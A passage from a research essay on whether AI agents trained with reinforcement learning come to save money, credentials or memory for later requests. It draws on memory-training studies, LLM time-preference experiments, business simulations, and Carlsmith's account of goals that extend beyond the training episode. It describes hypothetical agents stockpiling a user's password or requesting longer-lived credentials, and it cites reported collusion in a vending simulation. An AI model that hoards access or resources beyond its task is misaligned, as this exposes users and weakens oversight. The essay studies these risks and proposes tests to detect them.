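The result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from leaving better hints and how much from using them better. Per-request training alone could teach an agent to use hints. Training another copy whose hints received no credit from later tasks would separate the two effects. But the hint's only direct reward was for its format, so any pressure to record useful facts in it had to come from later tasks.

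### How averaging changes the credit for saving

The table applies each return to the running example, for a policy that cannot tell its position in the chain.

| Return for each action | Total credit, two requests | Total credit, three requests |
|---|---|---|
| Present reward only | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Sum of present and later rewards | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| The same sum with LaMer's discount of 0.6 | −0.02 | +0.06 |
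| Average of present and later rewards | 0 | about +0.07 |

The calculation leaves out GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation. It also leaves out an adjustment that Chen and colleagues made to balance positive and negative updates.

With two requests, averaging halves the first request's net gain of 0.2 but leaves the last request's loss of 0.1 unchanged, so they cancel. With three requests, the credits are 0.2/3, 0.2/2 and −0.1. For the four-task sequences in the experiment, the total would be about +0.12 with averaging, compared with +0.5 with summing.

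A larger average credit doesn't guarantee better training. Chen and colleagues first used the total reward of a sequence as a single score, but this didn't train the agent effectively on Frozenlake-Obscure. With this score, each action also gets credit for rewards from earlier tasks, which only adds noise. Chen and colleagues warn that their averages may work less well for longer sequences, where discounting or a limited window of future tasks might help.

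The loss on the last request doesn't apply to the hints. The agent writes each hint in a separate step after finishing a task, so writing it doesn't reduce the task's reward, apart from a penalty for length. Each hint that receives credit has at least one task after it. The prompt for this step includes an instruction to help with future tasks but not the number remaining. The agent therefore gets no practice in recognising when no tasks remain and it should stop saving.

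### Tasks that the agent can't solve from scratch

Training on a sequence doesn't reward saving if the saved material has no effect on later scores. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend tasks that require information the agent cannot have when it first enters the environment. They warn that the method might turn into ordinary training on one task at a time if the agent could in theory earn the maximum reward on every task from scratch.

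Frozenlake-Obscure meets this condition. If three holes surround the starting square, an agent that doesn't know the directions falls into one on its first move 75% of the time, however well it reasons. In other cases it may run out of moves before it works out the directions and reaches the goal. A hint from an earlier task removes the uncertainty about the directions.

The coding agent meets this condition only if some requests need more than their own allowance. If every request comes with $20 and none needs more than $5, the $18 left from yesterday can't raise today's score. Then b is zero, and even a return covering a hundred requests wouldn't reward saving credit. Chen and colleagues don't treat the condition as absolute, since even on solvable tasks an agent might learn to keep methods that had worked before.

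### From information to money

The agents in these experiments stored reflections, functions and facts about their environments, but none carried over money or computing time. Saving money for later, unlike writing a note, can leave an agent with less to spend on its current task. The LaMer agent's weaker first attempts come closest to this kind of sacrifice.

The agents also saved things because their prompts included instructions to write reflections, define reusable functions or update hints. Training could then improve what they stored and how they used it. The experiments don't show that an agent would start saving something its prompt didn't mention.

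Evidence on transfer to new domains is encouraging but limited. Chen and colleagues trained a model only on Frozenlake-Obscure, and it also got better at a game of combining invented elements by hidden recipes and at simulated file operations in a terminal. However, in sequences of different terminal tasks, the model did no better on later tasks than on early ones, so the hints probably don't explain its improvement on terminal tasks. Chen and colleagues suspect that these tasks had too little in common, and that the model's practice in managing information also helped it within each task.

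Developers could train an agent directly to save money by having a series of requests share one account, making credit scarce enough to affect later scores, and counting those scores in the returns for earlier requests. It is less clear whether an agent trained only to save information would also save money. It might have learned to help later tasks in any way it can, or only to write a useful hint when asked. Either would earn the same reward in training, but the coding agent would have a reason to leave $18 in the account only if it had learned to help later tasks more generally.

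An agent could also learn to save on requests where saving serves no purpose. In a simple two-action model, Chen and colleagues show that if one action is best in 80% of cases, policy-gradient training can lead an agent to choose it in the other 20% as well, at least for a long time. Similarly, saving may be useful on the first seven requests in a chain of eight, but an agent trained on such chains might still save on the eighth, even if it knew that no more requests would follow.

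Researchers could test for both kinds of spread by training one copy of a model on sequences with hints and another on the same tasks one at a time. They could then give each copy a shared account, without telling it to save, and vary whether it expects more requests. If the sequence-trained copy left more money than the other only when it expected more requests, it would probably have learned to provide for later tasks in general. If it left more whether or not it expected them, the cause could be a saving habit or ordinary thrift.

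## Memory that outlives the request

To train an agent on a sequence of tasks, developers have to deliberately link the tasks. But an agent can also learn to leave notes during a single request, if the request is so long that the agent needs them later in the same request. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and it can't use what falls outside the window unless it has written that down. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, describes a shift from memory systems that rely on developers' prompts to ones in which agents learn what to store through reinforcement learning.

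During training, an agent's notes can help it later in the same episode, so the reward at the end can reinforce writing them. After training, companies give agents a memory store that lasts from one request to the next. An agent that learned to write notes for its own later steps may keep writing them in this store, where they help with later requests, even though training never rewarded it for that.

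### Learning what to store

Yan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory-R1*, trained a pair of language models to answer questions about long conversations. The Memory Manager decides what to store, and the Answer Agent answers questions from the stored entries. Training the manager works as follows:

1. A language model extracts facts from a new turn of the conversation, and the system looks up related entries in memory.
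2. The manager adds an entry, updates one, deletes one or changes nothing.
3. The Answer Agent, whose weights stay fixed at this stage, answers a question using the resulting memory.
4. The manager receives a reward if the answer exactly matches the correct one.

Nobody has to label the right operation for training. In one conversation, a man adopts a dog called Buddy and later another called Scout. The untrained manager treated the second adoption as a contradiction and deleted the entry about Buddy. The trained manager updated the entry to include both dogs, so the Answer Agent can answer how many dogs he has.

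Training used only 152 questions. On the test questions, a judge model accepted 62.7% of the trained pair's answers, compared with 45.7% for Mem0, an existing memory system running on the same 8-billion-parameter model. Much of this gain came from better reading, since training the Answer Agent raised the score from 47.8% to 62.7%. Training also raised the pair's score on LongMemEval, a benchmark it had not trained on, from 44.2% to 55.4%. But with a different base model, one of the two training algorithms lowered the LongMemEval score from 53.2% to 47.4%.

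The manager never uses its own notes, and its reward depends entirely on whether they help a later reader. It can learn from this reward because the same training example includes the reader's answer. *Mem-T* (2026) points out that this learning gets harder as tasks grow, because an agent may spend hundreds of steps building its memory before a question arrives, and any given entry is irrelevant to most questions. It addresses this by starting from successful answers and crediting the operations that created the entries those answers relied on.

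### Putting a price on storage

Storing a fact costs the manager in Memory-R1 nothing directly. Wang, Takanobu and colleagues (2025), in *Mem-α*, added a small price. Their 4-billion-parameter agent reads a text in chunks and can insert, update or delete entries after each one. Its memory consists of a short summary, a list of facts and a list of dated events. At the end, a fixed search tool and a frozen language model answer questions from that memory. The reward for the agent's action at step t is

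r_t = r₁ + r₂,t + β·r₃ + γ·r₄,t

Here r₁ is the score on the later questions, r₂ is the share of memory operations that ran correctly, and r₄ is the share that a second model judged valid. The term r₃ penalizes a long memory and equals 1 minus the ratio of the memory's length to the original text's length. Every action gets the same r₁, so a note from the first chunk gets credit for answers given after the last chunk.

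In the running example's terms, r₁ includes the later benefit b, and r₃ deducts the cost c. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise describes the general goal as accepting a small immediate cost for a note that substantially improves the agent's later reasoning.

With β at 0.05 and 562 training examples, the average score rose from 0.389 to 0.642. The agent trained on texts of up to 30,000 tokens but also did well on texts of more than 400,000, so its skill did not depend on its writing being read soon afterward.

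Raising β, the weight on compression, to 0.4 cut the average memory from 7,900 tokens to 3,600 and the score to 0.509. The agent sometimes compressed too much. With β at 0.2, it cut its memory for one classification task from 6,500 tokens to 800, and its score on that task fell from 0.66 to 0.18. That loss of 0.48 was larger than the maximum reward for compression, 0.2. Training can therefore teach an agent to store too little even when the return includes the memory's later benefit.

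### Notes for the same request

Composer, Cursor's coding model, is closer to the coding agent in the running example because it writes for its own use. Cassano and Rush describe how it learned to do this in *Training Composer for longer horizons*. When the text of a task reaches a fixed length, the system prompts Composer to summarise it. Composer then continues from the summary and a short record of the plan and remaining work. The final reward applies to every token Composer produced, including the summaries, so training reinforces summaries that led to success and discourages ones that left out something important.

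This halved the errors that summarising caused, compared with a carefully written summarisation prompt, and the summaries were about one-fifth as long. In one task that took 170 turns, Composer reduced more than 100,000 tokens to about 1,000. Composer itself would be continuing the task, but in this one example its summary reads just like a note to a successor, with a list of remaining work "for the next assistant".

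### Why the habit would carry over

Suppose writing a note lowers the coding agent's reward by 0.01, and having the note adds 0.1 if a later step of the same request needs it. Writing the note increases the average reward when the chance of needing it is above 10%. Early in a request the chance might be 30%, for an average gain of 0.02. Near the end it might be 2%, for an average loss of 0.008.

Agents often don't know how much work remains in a request. An agent that did would learn to stop taking notes near the end. If half of its opportunities to write come early and half come late, an agent that can't tell them apart gains 0.006 per note on average, so it learns to write notes throughout. The late notes are wasted in training because the system deletes them, but if the store is kept between requests, they are available for the next one.

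The agent doesn't need to care about the next request for this to happen. It uses the same tool in the same way, and only the reader of its notes has changed. If developers kept training the agent on single requests, and it learned to recognise the end of one, the updates would slowly remove the late notes. In the one-weight model with a step size of 1, lowering their frequency from 99% to 50% would take about 13,500 requests, because each note lowers the reward so little.

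There is some evidence that note-writing skills carry over to new conditions. *Reasoning Cache* reports that models trained on short problems with summaries between stages could keep improving at lengths about ten times those in training, though still on one problem at a time. Tekparmak and Kaya's *mem-agent* (2025) is closer to the case of carrying memory from one request to the next. Its 4-billion-parameter agent keeps its memory in a folder of linked text files, which it reads and edits by running code. When the agent had to record new information in training, a judge compared the folder before and after with the correct fact. The agent was therefore rewarded for the note immediately, whether or not anyone used it.

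In Tekparmak and Kaya's test, one copy of the model updated the files, and a second copy with no record of the first one's work used them to answer a question. The untrained model passed none of the 11 update tasks, and the trained one passed eight. They then released the agent with software that keeps the same memory between conversations. The test is small, and it measures skill more than inclination. The prompt told the agent to save information without waiting for a request, but only if it was crucial and reusable.

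### Memory in deployed agents

Memory that persists between requests is now an ordinary product feature. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a directory where Claude models can create, edit and delete files that later conversations can read. When a developer turns the tool on, Anthropic's system adds an instruction to check the directory before doing anything else, record progress, and "ASSUME INTERRUPTION", since the context might be reset at any moment. An agent that follows this instruction should never stop taking notes. For projects that span several sessions, Anthropic also recommends ending each session with a record of what was finished and what remains.

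Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, takes notes for later sessions by default. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, it records information such as build commands and debugging insights, keeping what it judges would be useful in a future conversation. This is saving across requests, as the developers intend, because the agent uses tokens now so that a later session starts better informed. Per-request training can support such behaviour by rewarding the agent for following instructions, without rewarding any later benefit.

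An agent working for one person may read memories saved during another person's request. Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers* describes a version of Claude that keeps a separate memory for each private chat channel but shares what it learns in public channels across the whole workspace.

Memory also helps within a single task, which gives companies a reason to train agents to use it. In Anthropic's internal test of agents that search for information, automatically clearing old material from the context improved performance by 29%. Adding the memory tool raised the improvement to 39%.

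Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, used the file system as its memory without being told to. It often wrote summaries for the user and for its own future reference. It also consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left. An agent that expects to run out of tokens has a good reason to take notes for its current task, so these notes are weak evidence that it was preparing for later tasks.

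### A store as a sign of later requests

An agent can also save resources because it infers from what it reads that more requests are coming, even though its weights haven't changed since training. It may have started every training request in an empty container, but in deployment it finds a directory called "memories", dated notes from earlier sessions, and perhaps an instruction to leave things ready for the next session.

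In the running example, saving takes 0.1 from the current request and adds 0.3 to the next, so an agent that wants later requests to go well should save when it thinks the chance of another request using the same store is above one third. It may put the chance well below that in an empty container, but it should put it far higher in a directory with notes from 20 earlier sessions, each of which was followed by another. The agent could start saving on its first day in use, with no further training.

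The store can only lead the agent to expect later requests. The agent also needs a reason to act on that expectation, and training on single requests doesn't provide one. The reason could come from an instruction, or from a general aim of being helpful that the agent acquired some other way. An evaluation that starts every task in an empty container could miss this kind of saving altogether.

### A password left for the next request

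On Monday, a user gives the coding agent the password to a test database. The task is long, and in training the agent often lost details like this when its context filled up, so it saves the password and the results of a slow test run in its memory directory. It later reads both and finishes the job. On Tuesday, it gets a request from another user, checks the directory, and finds a working password that nobody gave it for this task.

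If the agent recorded the password to finish Monday's work, this is ordinary record-keeping, and the benefit on Tuesday is accidental. If it kept the password because a later request might need it, this is stockpiling. The security problem on Tuesday is the same either way, but the motive helps predict what else the agent will do. An agent that saves for later requests might also ask for a password that lasts a month when the task needs it for only an hour.

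Other training may stop an agent from saving passwords. Anthropic reports that Claude usually refuses to write sensitive information to memory, and advises developers who need a stronger guarantee to filter it out themselves. An agent is more likely to leave behind the cached test results, since it has little reason to refuse to store them.

Researchers can't tell from the file alone why the agent wrote it. They could find out by separately varying whether the agent's context might be cleared during the task and whether the store is kept after the task ends, and by telling the agent which conditions apply.

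| Why the agent records the password | Context may be cleared, store deleted afterwards | Context safe, store kept afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| For its own later steps | Records it | Does not |
| For later requests | Does not | Records it |
| From habit | Records it | Records it |

The agent should not be told to take notes in either condition, because notes it took only to follow instructions would look like a habit. Nobody appears to have published this comparison.

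Logs from ordinary use are weaker evidence. Failing to delete the password on Monday evening shows little, because an agent that wrote it down for its own use gains nothing by deleting it. A log would be stronger evidence if it showed that the agent first wrote the password down after its last use of the database, when it knew the task was finished. The note could no longer help with Monday's request, so the agent would have written it either out of habit or to save it for later. If the agent had also created a second password that Monday's task never used, habit would be a much less likely explanation.

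## Saving habits learned from human text

An agent that records a password out of habit may have had the habit before reinforcement learning began. In pretraining, a model learns to predict large amounts of mostly human text, and people write a great deal about saving, including keeping household budgets and emergency funds, backing up files and leaving notes for the next shift. A model that learned from such text might leave $18 in an account because that is what careful people do. Per-request training would then only need to leave the habit in place.

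Models seem to pick up human preferences. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026), Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans choose between paired life stories that differed in things like income, longevity and working conditions. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. A model that had learned only the average preference could do this, because individual preferences vary. The result also doesn't show which stage of training the preferences came from.

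### Money now or money later

The usual test of patience is a choice between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. Early results suggested that models were less patient than people. In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) found that GPT-3.5 preferred the earlier reward whatever the amounts, and that GPT-4 discounted later rewards considerably more than people do. Both models were more patient in German and Mandarin, which mark the future tense only weakly. The review *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) also lists stronger discounting among the ways models differ from people.

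*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite for small Qwen3 models, based on a standard questionnaire with 27 such choices. Researchers usually summarise the answers with a number k, where a reward of A dollars after D days is worth A/(1 + kD) dollars today. For people k was about 0.013, and for the models it was below 0.005. At those values, $100 in 30 days is worth about $72 today based on people's answers and at least $87 based on the models' answers. The older and newer models all learned from human text, so pretraining on it doesn't by itself determine how patient a model will be.

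Some of this patience may come from calculating interest. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh et al., 2025) offered 12 models choices such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. Waiting earns about 5% in four weeks, which compounds to about 95% a year. So a model that works out the interest rate should wait, whether or not it has a habit of saving.

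The answers also depend heavily on the model and the wording. When Mazyaki and colleagues told the models to be future-oriented or present-oriented, only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini changed their choices nearly as much as the test allowed. GPT-4o became less patient when told to think of the future. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied the delay and the extra payment for waiting, and found that most models' choices did not respond as expected. *LLM economicus?* (2024) had already found that most models struggled to behave consistently across economic settings.

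An agent that saves for a purpose should stop when saving can no longer serve that purpose. Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested something similar by offering 30 models either $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years. In some prompts the money had to arrive within one to five years, which ruled out the larger sum. Qwen3-4B still chose the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended mainly on the order of the options. Only frontier models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude family, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. The smaller Claude models did so with a crude rule that failed at longer horizons. A model that ignores such deadlines might also leave credit unspent in an account it knows will close that night.

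### Savings advice over a lifetime

In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) tested what would happen if people followed a model's advice for their whole lives. About 1,000 American adults wrote prompts asking for help with spending and investing. The researchers then simulated 1,000 people from the age of 22. For each simulated year, they took a prompt from a respondent similar to the simulated person, inserted that person's current age, income and savings, and sent it to GPT-5.2. A second model turned the advice into amounts of money. GPT-5.2 had no memory of earlier years, so one year's advice could affect the next only through the person's finances.

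With this advice, almost everyone in the simulation had more than $10,000 by age 30, whereas over 20% of the real respondents in every age group had less than that. To reproduce GPT-5.2's advice, a standard economic model needed a yearly discount factor of 1.034, which means valuing next year's consumption 3.4% more than this year's. The estimate was 1.032 for GPT-5.6 Terra and 1.054 for Gemini 3 Flash. A structured prompt that mentioned life-cycle planning lowered GPT-5.2's figure to 0.990.

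GPT-5.2 seemed to follow common rules of thumb more than a plan. Of the saving rates it recommended, 31% were multiples of 10%. More than 98% of the withdrawals it recommended in retirement were at or below 4% of assets, in line with a well-known rule among financial advisers. When simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by about half, and GPT-5.2 recommended cutting their spending by a similar proportion, even when they had enough savings to avoid the cut. An agent that was planning ahead would have used those savings, so the recommendation looks more like a habit learned from personal-finance writing.

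However, GPT-5.2 was advising other people, and it may save differently when managing its own resources. Choukhmane and colleagues also suggest that the recommended saving may be high because people tend to save less than they are told to.

### Agents that run a business

In business simulations, the model manages the money itself. The best known is *Vending-Bench* (2025), in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine. Each subtask is simple, but performance often gets worse over long runs. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a later version that lasts a full simulated year, adds adversarial suppliers and averages each model's score over five runs. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports on a competitive version in which Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3.

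*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) explains that simulations of this kind score agents by their accumulated balance. A high balance is good evidence that an agent trades profitably, but not that it has a habit of saving. The agent must spend money on stock to make a profit, and any cash it keeps counts towards its score on the same year-long task.

*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) measures reserves more directly, by putting agents in charge of a simulated company's finances. The human experts' lowest cash balance was $14.3 million, compared with $9.6 million for the models. Only 16% of the model runs survived to the end, and five of the 11 models had no surviving runs. GPT-5.4 stayed passive until its cash ran out. So GPT models don't reliably maintain an emergency fund, even though they recommend one to other people.

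Agents also have trouble saving other resources. In *OutfitterBench* (Huang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), seven frontier models ran an equipment rental business for 200 days and handled about 1,100 reservation requests. Accepting one reservation could mean turning down a better one later. Several models did worse than a simple rule-based program, and only the best model consistently beat it. Some models made commitments that conflicted with earlier ones, which suggests that poor record-keeping was part of the problem.

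*AllocBench* (2026) comes closest to testing whether agents save across requests. It tests whether they will spend a fixed amount of resources now on a tool that reduces what later tasks use. Frontier models could divide up a budget in an abstract version of the problem but failed when they had to decide whether to build real tools. Training on the abstract version did not necessarily help with the real one. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found only a weak correlation, about 0.35, between how capable an agent was and how well it could predict its remaining resource use.

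These results make it less likely that pretraining gives agents a strong, general habit of saving. It may instead give them knowledge of what prudent people do, which they apply only in some situations.

### How a penalty preserves cheap saving

Even a weak habit could matter if per-request training left it alone. Some training methods discourage the model from changing too much by subtracting a penalty from the reward. The quantity to maximise becomes

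E[r] − β · KL(π‖π₀)

where π is the current policy, π₀ is a reference policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the current policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the policy that maximises this quantity:

π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

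Here x is an output and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the running example, saving lowers the present reward by c. Dividing the probability of saving by the probability of not saving removes Z and leaves

odds of saving after training = odds before training · exp(−c/β)

Training that never rewards saving can leave much of the habit in place if saving lowers the reward only slightly. Suppose the reference policy saves on 20% of requests, which is odds of 0.25, and β = 0.05. If saving lowers the reward by 0.01, training multiplies the odds by exp(−0.2), or 0.82, and the agent still saves on about 17% of requests. If saving lowers the reward by 0.1, training multiplies the odds by exp(−2), or 0.14, and the agent saves on about 3%.

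The outcome depends on the ratio of c to β, and β varies widely in practice. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) used a β of 0.04 in some experiments and 0.001 when training language models on school maths problems.

| Cost of saving | Saving after training, β = 0.05 | Saving after training, β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.001 | 19.7% | 8.4% |
| 0.01 | 17% | 0.001% |
| 0.1 | 3.3% | practically none |

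According to *BFS-PO* (2026), the reference is usually the model as it was just before reinforcement learning began, which may already have had training beyond pretraining. Some methods also replace the reference with the current model from time to time. If training reaches the optimum before each replacement, each round multiplies the odds of saving by exp(−c/β). With a cost of c = 0.01 and β = 0.05, ten rounds would lower saving from 20% to about 3%.

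The formula is only a guide to what real training does. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that practical algorithms often optimise approximations of this objective. A training run may also stop long before reaching the optimum.

### Training without the penalty

Many recent training recipes drop the penalty, including DAPO, a variant of GRPO, as *BFS-PO* notes. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which trains a model for science and maths problems, drops it because the reference model would not fit in memory alongside the model being trained.

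Without the penalty, nothing offsets the reward lost by saving. In the one-weight model with a step size of 1, if saving lowers the reward by 0.01, training reduces saving from 20% to 17% in about 130 requests. The penalty with β = 0.05 would stop the decline at 17%. Without it, saving falls to about 3% after roughly 3,000 requests and keeps falling. Whether a habit that lowers reward only slightly survives then depends on how long training lasts and how large the updates are.

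If a saving habit doesn't reduce reward, only updates aimed at other behaviour are likely to weaken it. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that when many policies solve a new task, reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts tends to find one close to the original. This suggests that such updates will change the model only slightly, which should help preserve the habit. It wouldn't protect a habit that reduces reward, because a policy without that habit earns more. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes the low rate of forgetting to training on the model's own attempts, rather than to the KL penalty.

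Other results suggest that this protection is limited. *APO* (2025) compared training with and without the penalty for a model that handles images and text. Without the penalty, the model did better on reasoning tasks at first but later got worse, and it did consistently worse on general benchmarks. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) studied distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another, and found that the size of the updates affected forgetting much more than whether the training text came from the model being trained.

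These studies all measured skills and knowledge, and a habit of saving may not behave the same way. Still, free saving seems likely to survive a short training run with small updates, but less likely to survive a long one with large updates.

### Savers, spenders and contractors

Human text also describes people who don't save. *Why wait?* (2026) observes that people commonly see patience as a virtue, yet "impatience is universal". Office managers spend what is left of the annual budget so that next year's won't shrink. Contractors finish a job, clear up and send the bill. A model trained on this text could continue any of these patterns, and which one may depend on the role it takes itself to play.

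The coding agent's role is closer to a contractor's than to a householder's. It works for a client, on a job with a clear end, using the client's money. Few people would call a contractor thrifty for keeping one client's money to spend on the next client's job. If the assistant role leads the agent to act like a contractor, it may finish the job using little of the budget or use the whole budget to do the job well, but in either case it would not save for later requests.

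Some evidence suggests that the role a model is given affects its patience. Mazyaki and colleagues told models to act as a finance minister, or as a human living through a national disaster. DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini favoured later rewards in the minister role and earlier ones in the disaster role. Both leaned towards later rewards when told to act as an AI assistant, so the assistant role doesn't always make a model short-sighted. But choosing between sums of money is very different from fixing a failing test on a client's budget.

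Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked at when the choice forms inside Qwen3-4B. The internal signals for the sooner and later options overlapped heavily at the end of the user's message, but had separated by the end of the marker that opens the assistant's turn. This fits the idea that taking up the assistant's role settles the choice. However, the model also has to start answering at that point, so the signals might separate there whatever role it was playing.

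Another possibility is that models learn prudence after pretraining, from people who reward sensible advice. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) states a similar view in its title. Such training could explain why GPT-5.2's advice resembles a financial adviser's recommendations more than what most people do. Later training can create an economic preference. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) fine-tuned an open model towards chosen levels of risk tolerance, and its choices closely matched those levels.

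### Comparing a pretrained model with its successor

Nearly all the evidence on saving resources comes from models that had further training after pretraining, so it can't show when the habit began. Researchers could find out by testing a model after pretraining and again after each later stage. If the pretrained model already saves, human text is the likely source. If saving first appears after a later stage, later training must be the cause, and that training could include long tasks that reward saving for later steps.

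Pretrained models are hard to test with direct questions. *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?* (2024) found that a pretrained Llama model's choices depended largely on the order of the action labels. A fairer test would be to give the model an unfinished work log and measure how likely it is to continue the log with saving or with spending. Researchers could write three versions of the log, one each for a householder, a contractor and an AI assistant. If the model saved in the householder's log but not in the other two, it would have learned to save but not to connect saving with the assistant's role.

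Researchers could test how per-request training affects the habit by training several copies of the agent from the same starting point, with the same penalty but a different amount of reward lost by saving, c. If the formula holds, the natural logarithm of the odds of saving should fall by c/β. At β = 0.05, it should fall by 0.2 when c is 0.01 and by 2 when c is 0.1. The odds should not change for a copy that loses no reward by saving. If that copy also stopped saving, general drift or the assistant role would explain the change better than the lost reward.

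## Saving learned inside one long task and carried beyond it

Reinforcement learning can also teach an agent a habit of saving that it did not learn from human text. Training on a long task rewards the agent for rationing whatever the task uses up, and the agent may keep rationing when the task no longer requires it.

Suppose the coding agent has a $20 budget for a six-hour job. Early on, it can rent a large machine for $15 or a small one for $3. Some jobs later need a $10 database, and the agent fails them if it rented the large machine. Both stages fall within one episode, so the return for renting the small machine includes the later success, and training reinforces that choice. No state or credit has to carry over from another request.

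The agent might learn to save credit only while the current job may need it, or it might learn to save credit always. Both rules lead to the same choices until the end of the job, so training can favor one over the other only if spending at the end would raise the score. For example, if a final $2 test would catch a bug, an agent that always saves credit skips the test and sometimes loses marks. If nothing useful is left to buy, both rules leave the same balance and earn the same grade.

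What happens on later requests depends on what the agent learned. An agent with a habit of keeping credit leaves some for later requests without considering them. An agent that values resources for their own sake might also ask for more than a request needs. Only an agent that wants later requests to go well would be saving for them on purpose.

### Ten minutes of gold coins

Training can leave open whether a model's goal extends beyond the task. In Carlsmith's example, a model is trained to collect gold coins in ten-minute episodes but ends up wanting them for all time. Both goals earn the same reward as long as the model never has a chance to give up coins during an episode for more coins afterward. Carlsmith thinks the longer-term goal could form early in training, when a model may not know that other episodes exist.

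Something other than reward then determines which goal the model learns. The goal with no time limit may be simpler, and gradient descent may favour simpler goals. That goal could even earn slightly more reward, if leaving out the time limit gave the model more capacity for finding coins. Carlsmith compares this to evolution, which has run for only a few billion years and so cannot have selected people for the effects of their actions a trillion years later. Some people still try to influence the future that far ahead.

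The equivalent for the coding agent would be learning to want tests to pass in general, instead of this test to pass today. It would then have the far-sighted objective that Turner and colleagues' argument about keeping options open requires, and it would still value the $18 after finishing today's request.

### Whether goals have time limits by default

The main argument for expecting such goals is that a model would have to learn a time limit in addition to the goal itself. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that has five minutes to solve a maths problem. It may learn the goal of getting the problem solved, and that goal includes no time limit.

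His main counter-argument is that training never directly rewards the longer-term goal, and penalises it whenever it leads the model to sacrifice reward. For example, the maths model might spend its five minutes writing to the world's mathematicians because that seems more likely to get the problem solved eventually. It would then get no marks for the problem, so training would make it less likely to write such letters.

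I find this counter-argument convincing for letter-writing but less so for saving. Writing the letter uses up all the time the model has for the problem, whereas leaving $18 in an account at the end of a job often doesn't lower the score. In those cases, training neither penalises nor rewards the longer-term goal.

A long-term goal could also appear later, when a model with many separate habits and impulses reflects on them and tries to work out what its goals are. Carlsmith describes this possibility but doubts that human philosophers are a good guide to what models would do. Many people do demanding work without ever systematising their goals, and many who do reflect still choose short-term ones. The coding agent might likewise keep a set of separate habits, including saving credit, and never form a general goal that explains them.

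### Steps, tokens and days

It is also unclear how a model would represent a time limit. Carlsmith's incentivized episode is a span of calendar time, but a model in training may more naturally learn to count steps, tokens or clicks. He imagines an assistant that learns to finish each task within 100 clicks. That limit has no fixed length in hours, since a user might wait a week before replying. He thinks this mismatch makes goals that extend past the episode more likely.

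The account balance could cause a similar mismatch for the coding agent. In training, every request starts with a fresh $20, so an agent that learns to make the balance last behaves the same as one that learns to make it last only until the request ends. On a shared account, the balance carries over between requests, and an agent that had learned to make it last might treat a month of requests as one long job.

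However, a goal can stay within the episode without mentioning time. Carlsmith points out that a model might care only that its answer is honest, not about what follows from it. Similarly, if the coding agent has learned to want one particular test to pass, it has no use for the money after that.

### Training for long-horizon work

The counter-argument about sacrificed reward still applies when episodes are longer. Carlsmith considers month-long episodes, where training directly penalises a model for ignoring what happens three weeks later but gives no reward for anything after the month ends. Training would therefore still disfavour a model that gave up reward within the month for the sake of the distant future.

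Even so, he thinks longer episodes make goals beyond the episode somewhat more likely. A model trained on them has more practice reasoning about distant consequences and knows more about what those consequences will be, so it already has more of the abilities it would need to pursue a longer-term goal. He also has a vaguer intuition that a model used to caring about a month or a year is more likely to start caring about the indefinite future, but he admits he can't justify it. Appealing to simplicity doesn't obviously help, since five minutes is not a much simpler limit than a month.

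Developers have reasons to train for the long term anyway. Companies want agents that can pursue profit over a year. Safety training is also meant to address harm that happens after the conversation ends, because a model should refuse to help build a bomb even if nobody will set it off for a decade.

Carlsmith argues that some long-term work does not require a model with long-term goals. For example, a model that cares only about the reward for its next suggestion could help someone who wants to make a billion dollars legally within a year and doesn't know how, provided the person can recognise good suggestions. This resembles MONA, in which an overseer's approval replaces later rewards. But the overseer may be unable to judge the steps of a very hard project, and developers may find it cheaper to train on the whole project.

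### Keys and chests

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) report the classic experiment on over-collecting in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They use "goal misgeneralization" for cases where an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

Their agent moved through a maze containing keys and chests. It picked up keys by touching them and opened a chest by touching it while holding a key, which used up the key. Only opening chests earned reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so the agent could never have too many keys. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agents were small neural networks that saw the maze as an image and trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels.

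In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory display. Collecting spare keys delayed opening the remaining chests, but the discount rate was 0.999 per step, so a delay of 100 steps reduced a chest's value by only about 10%.

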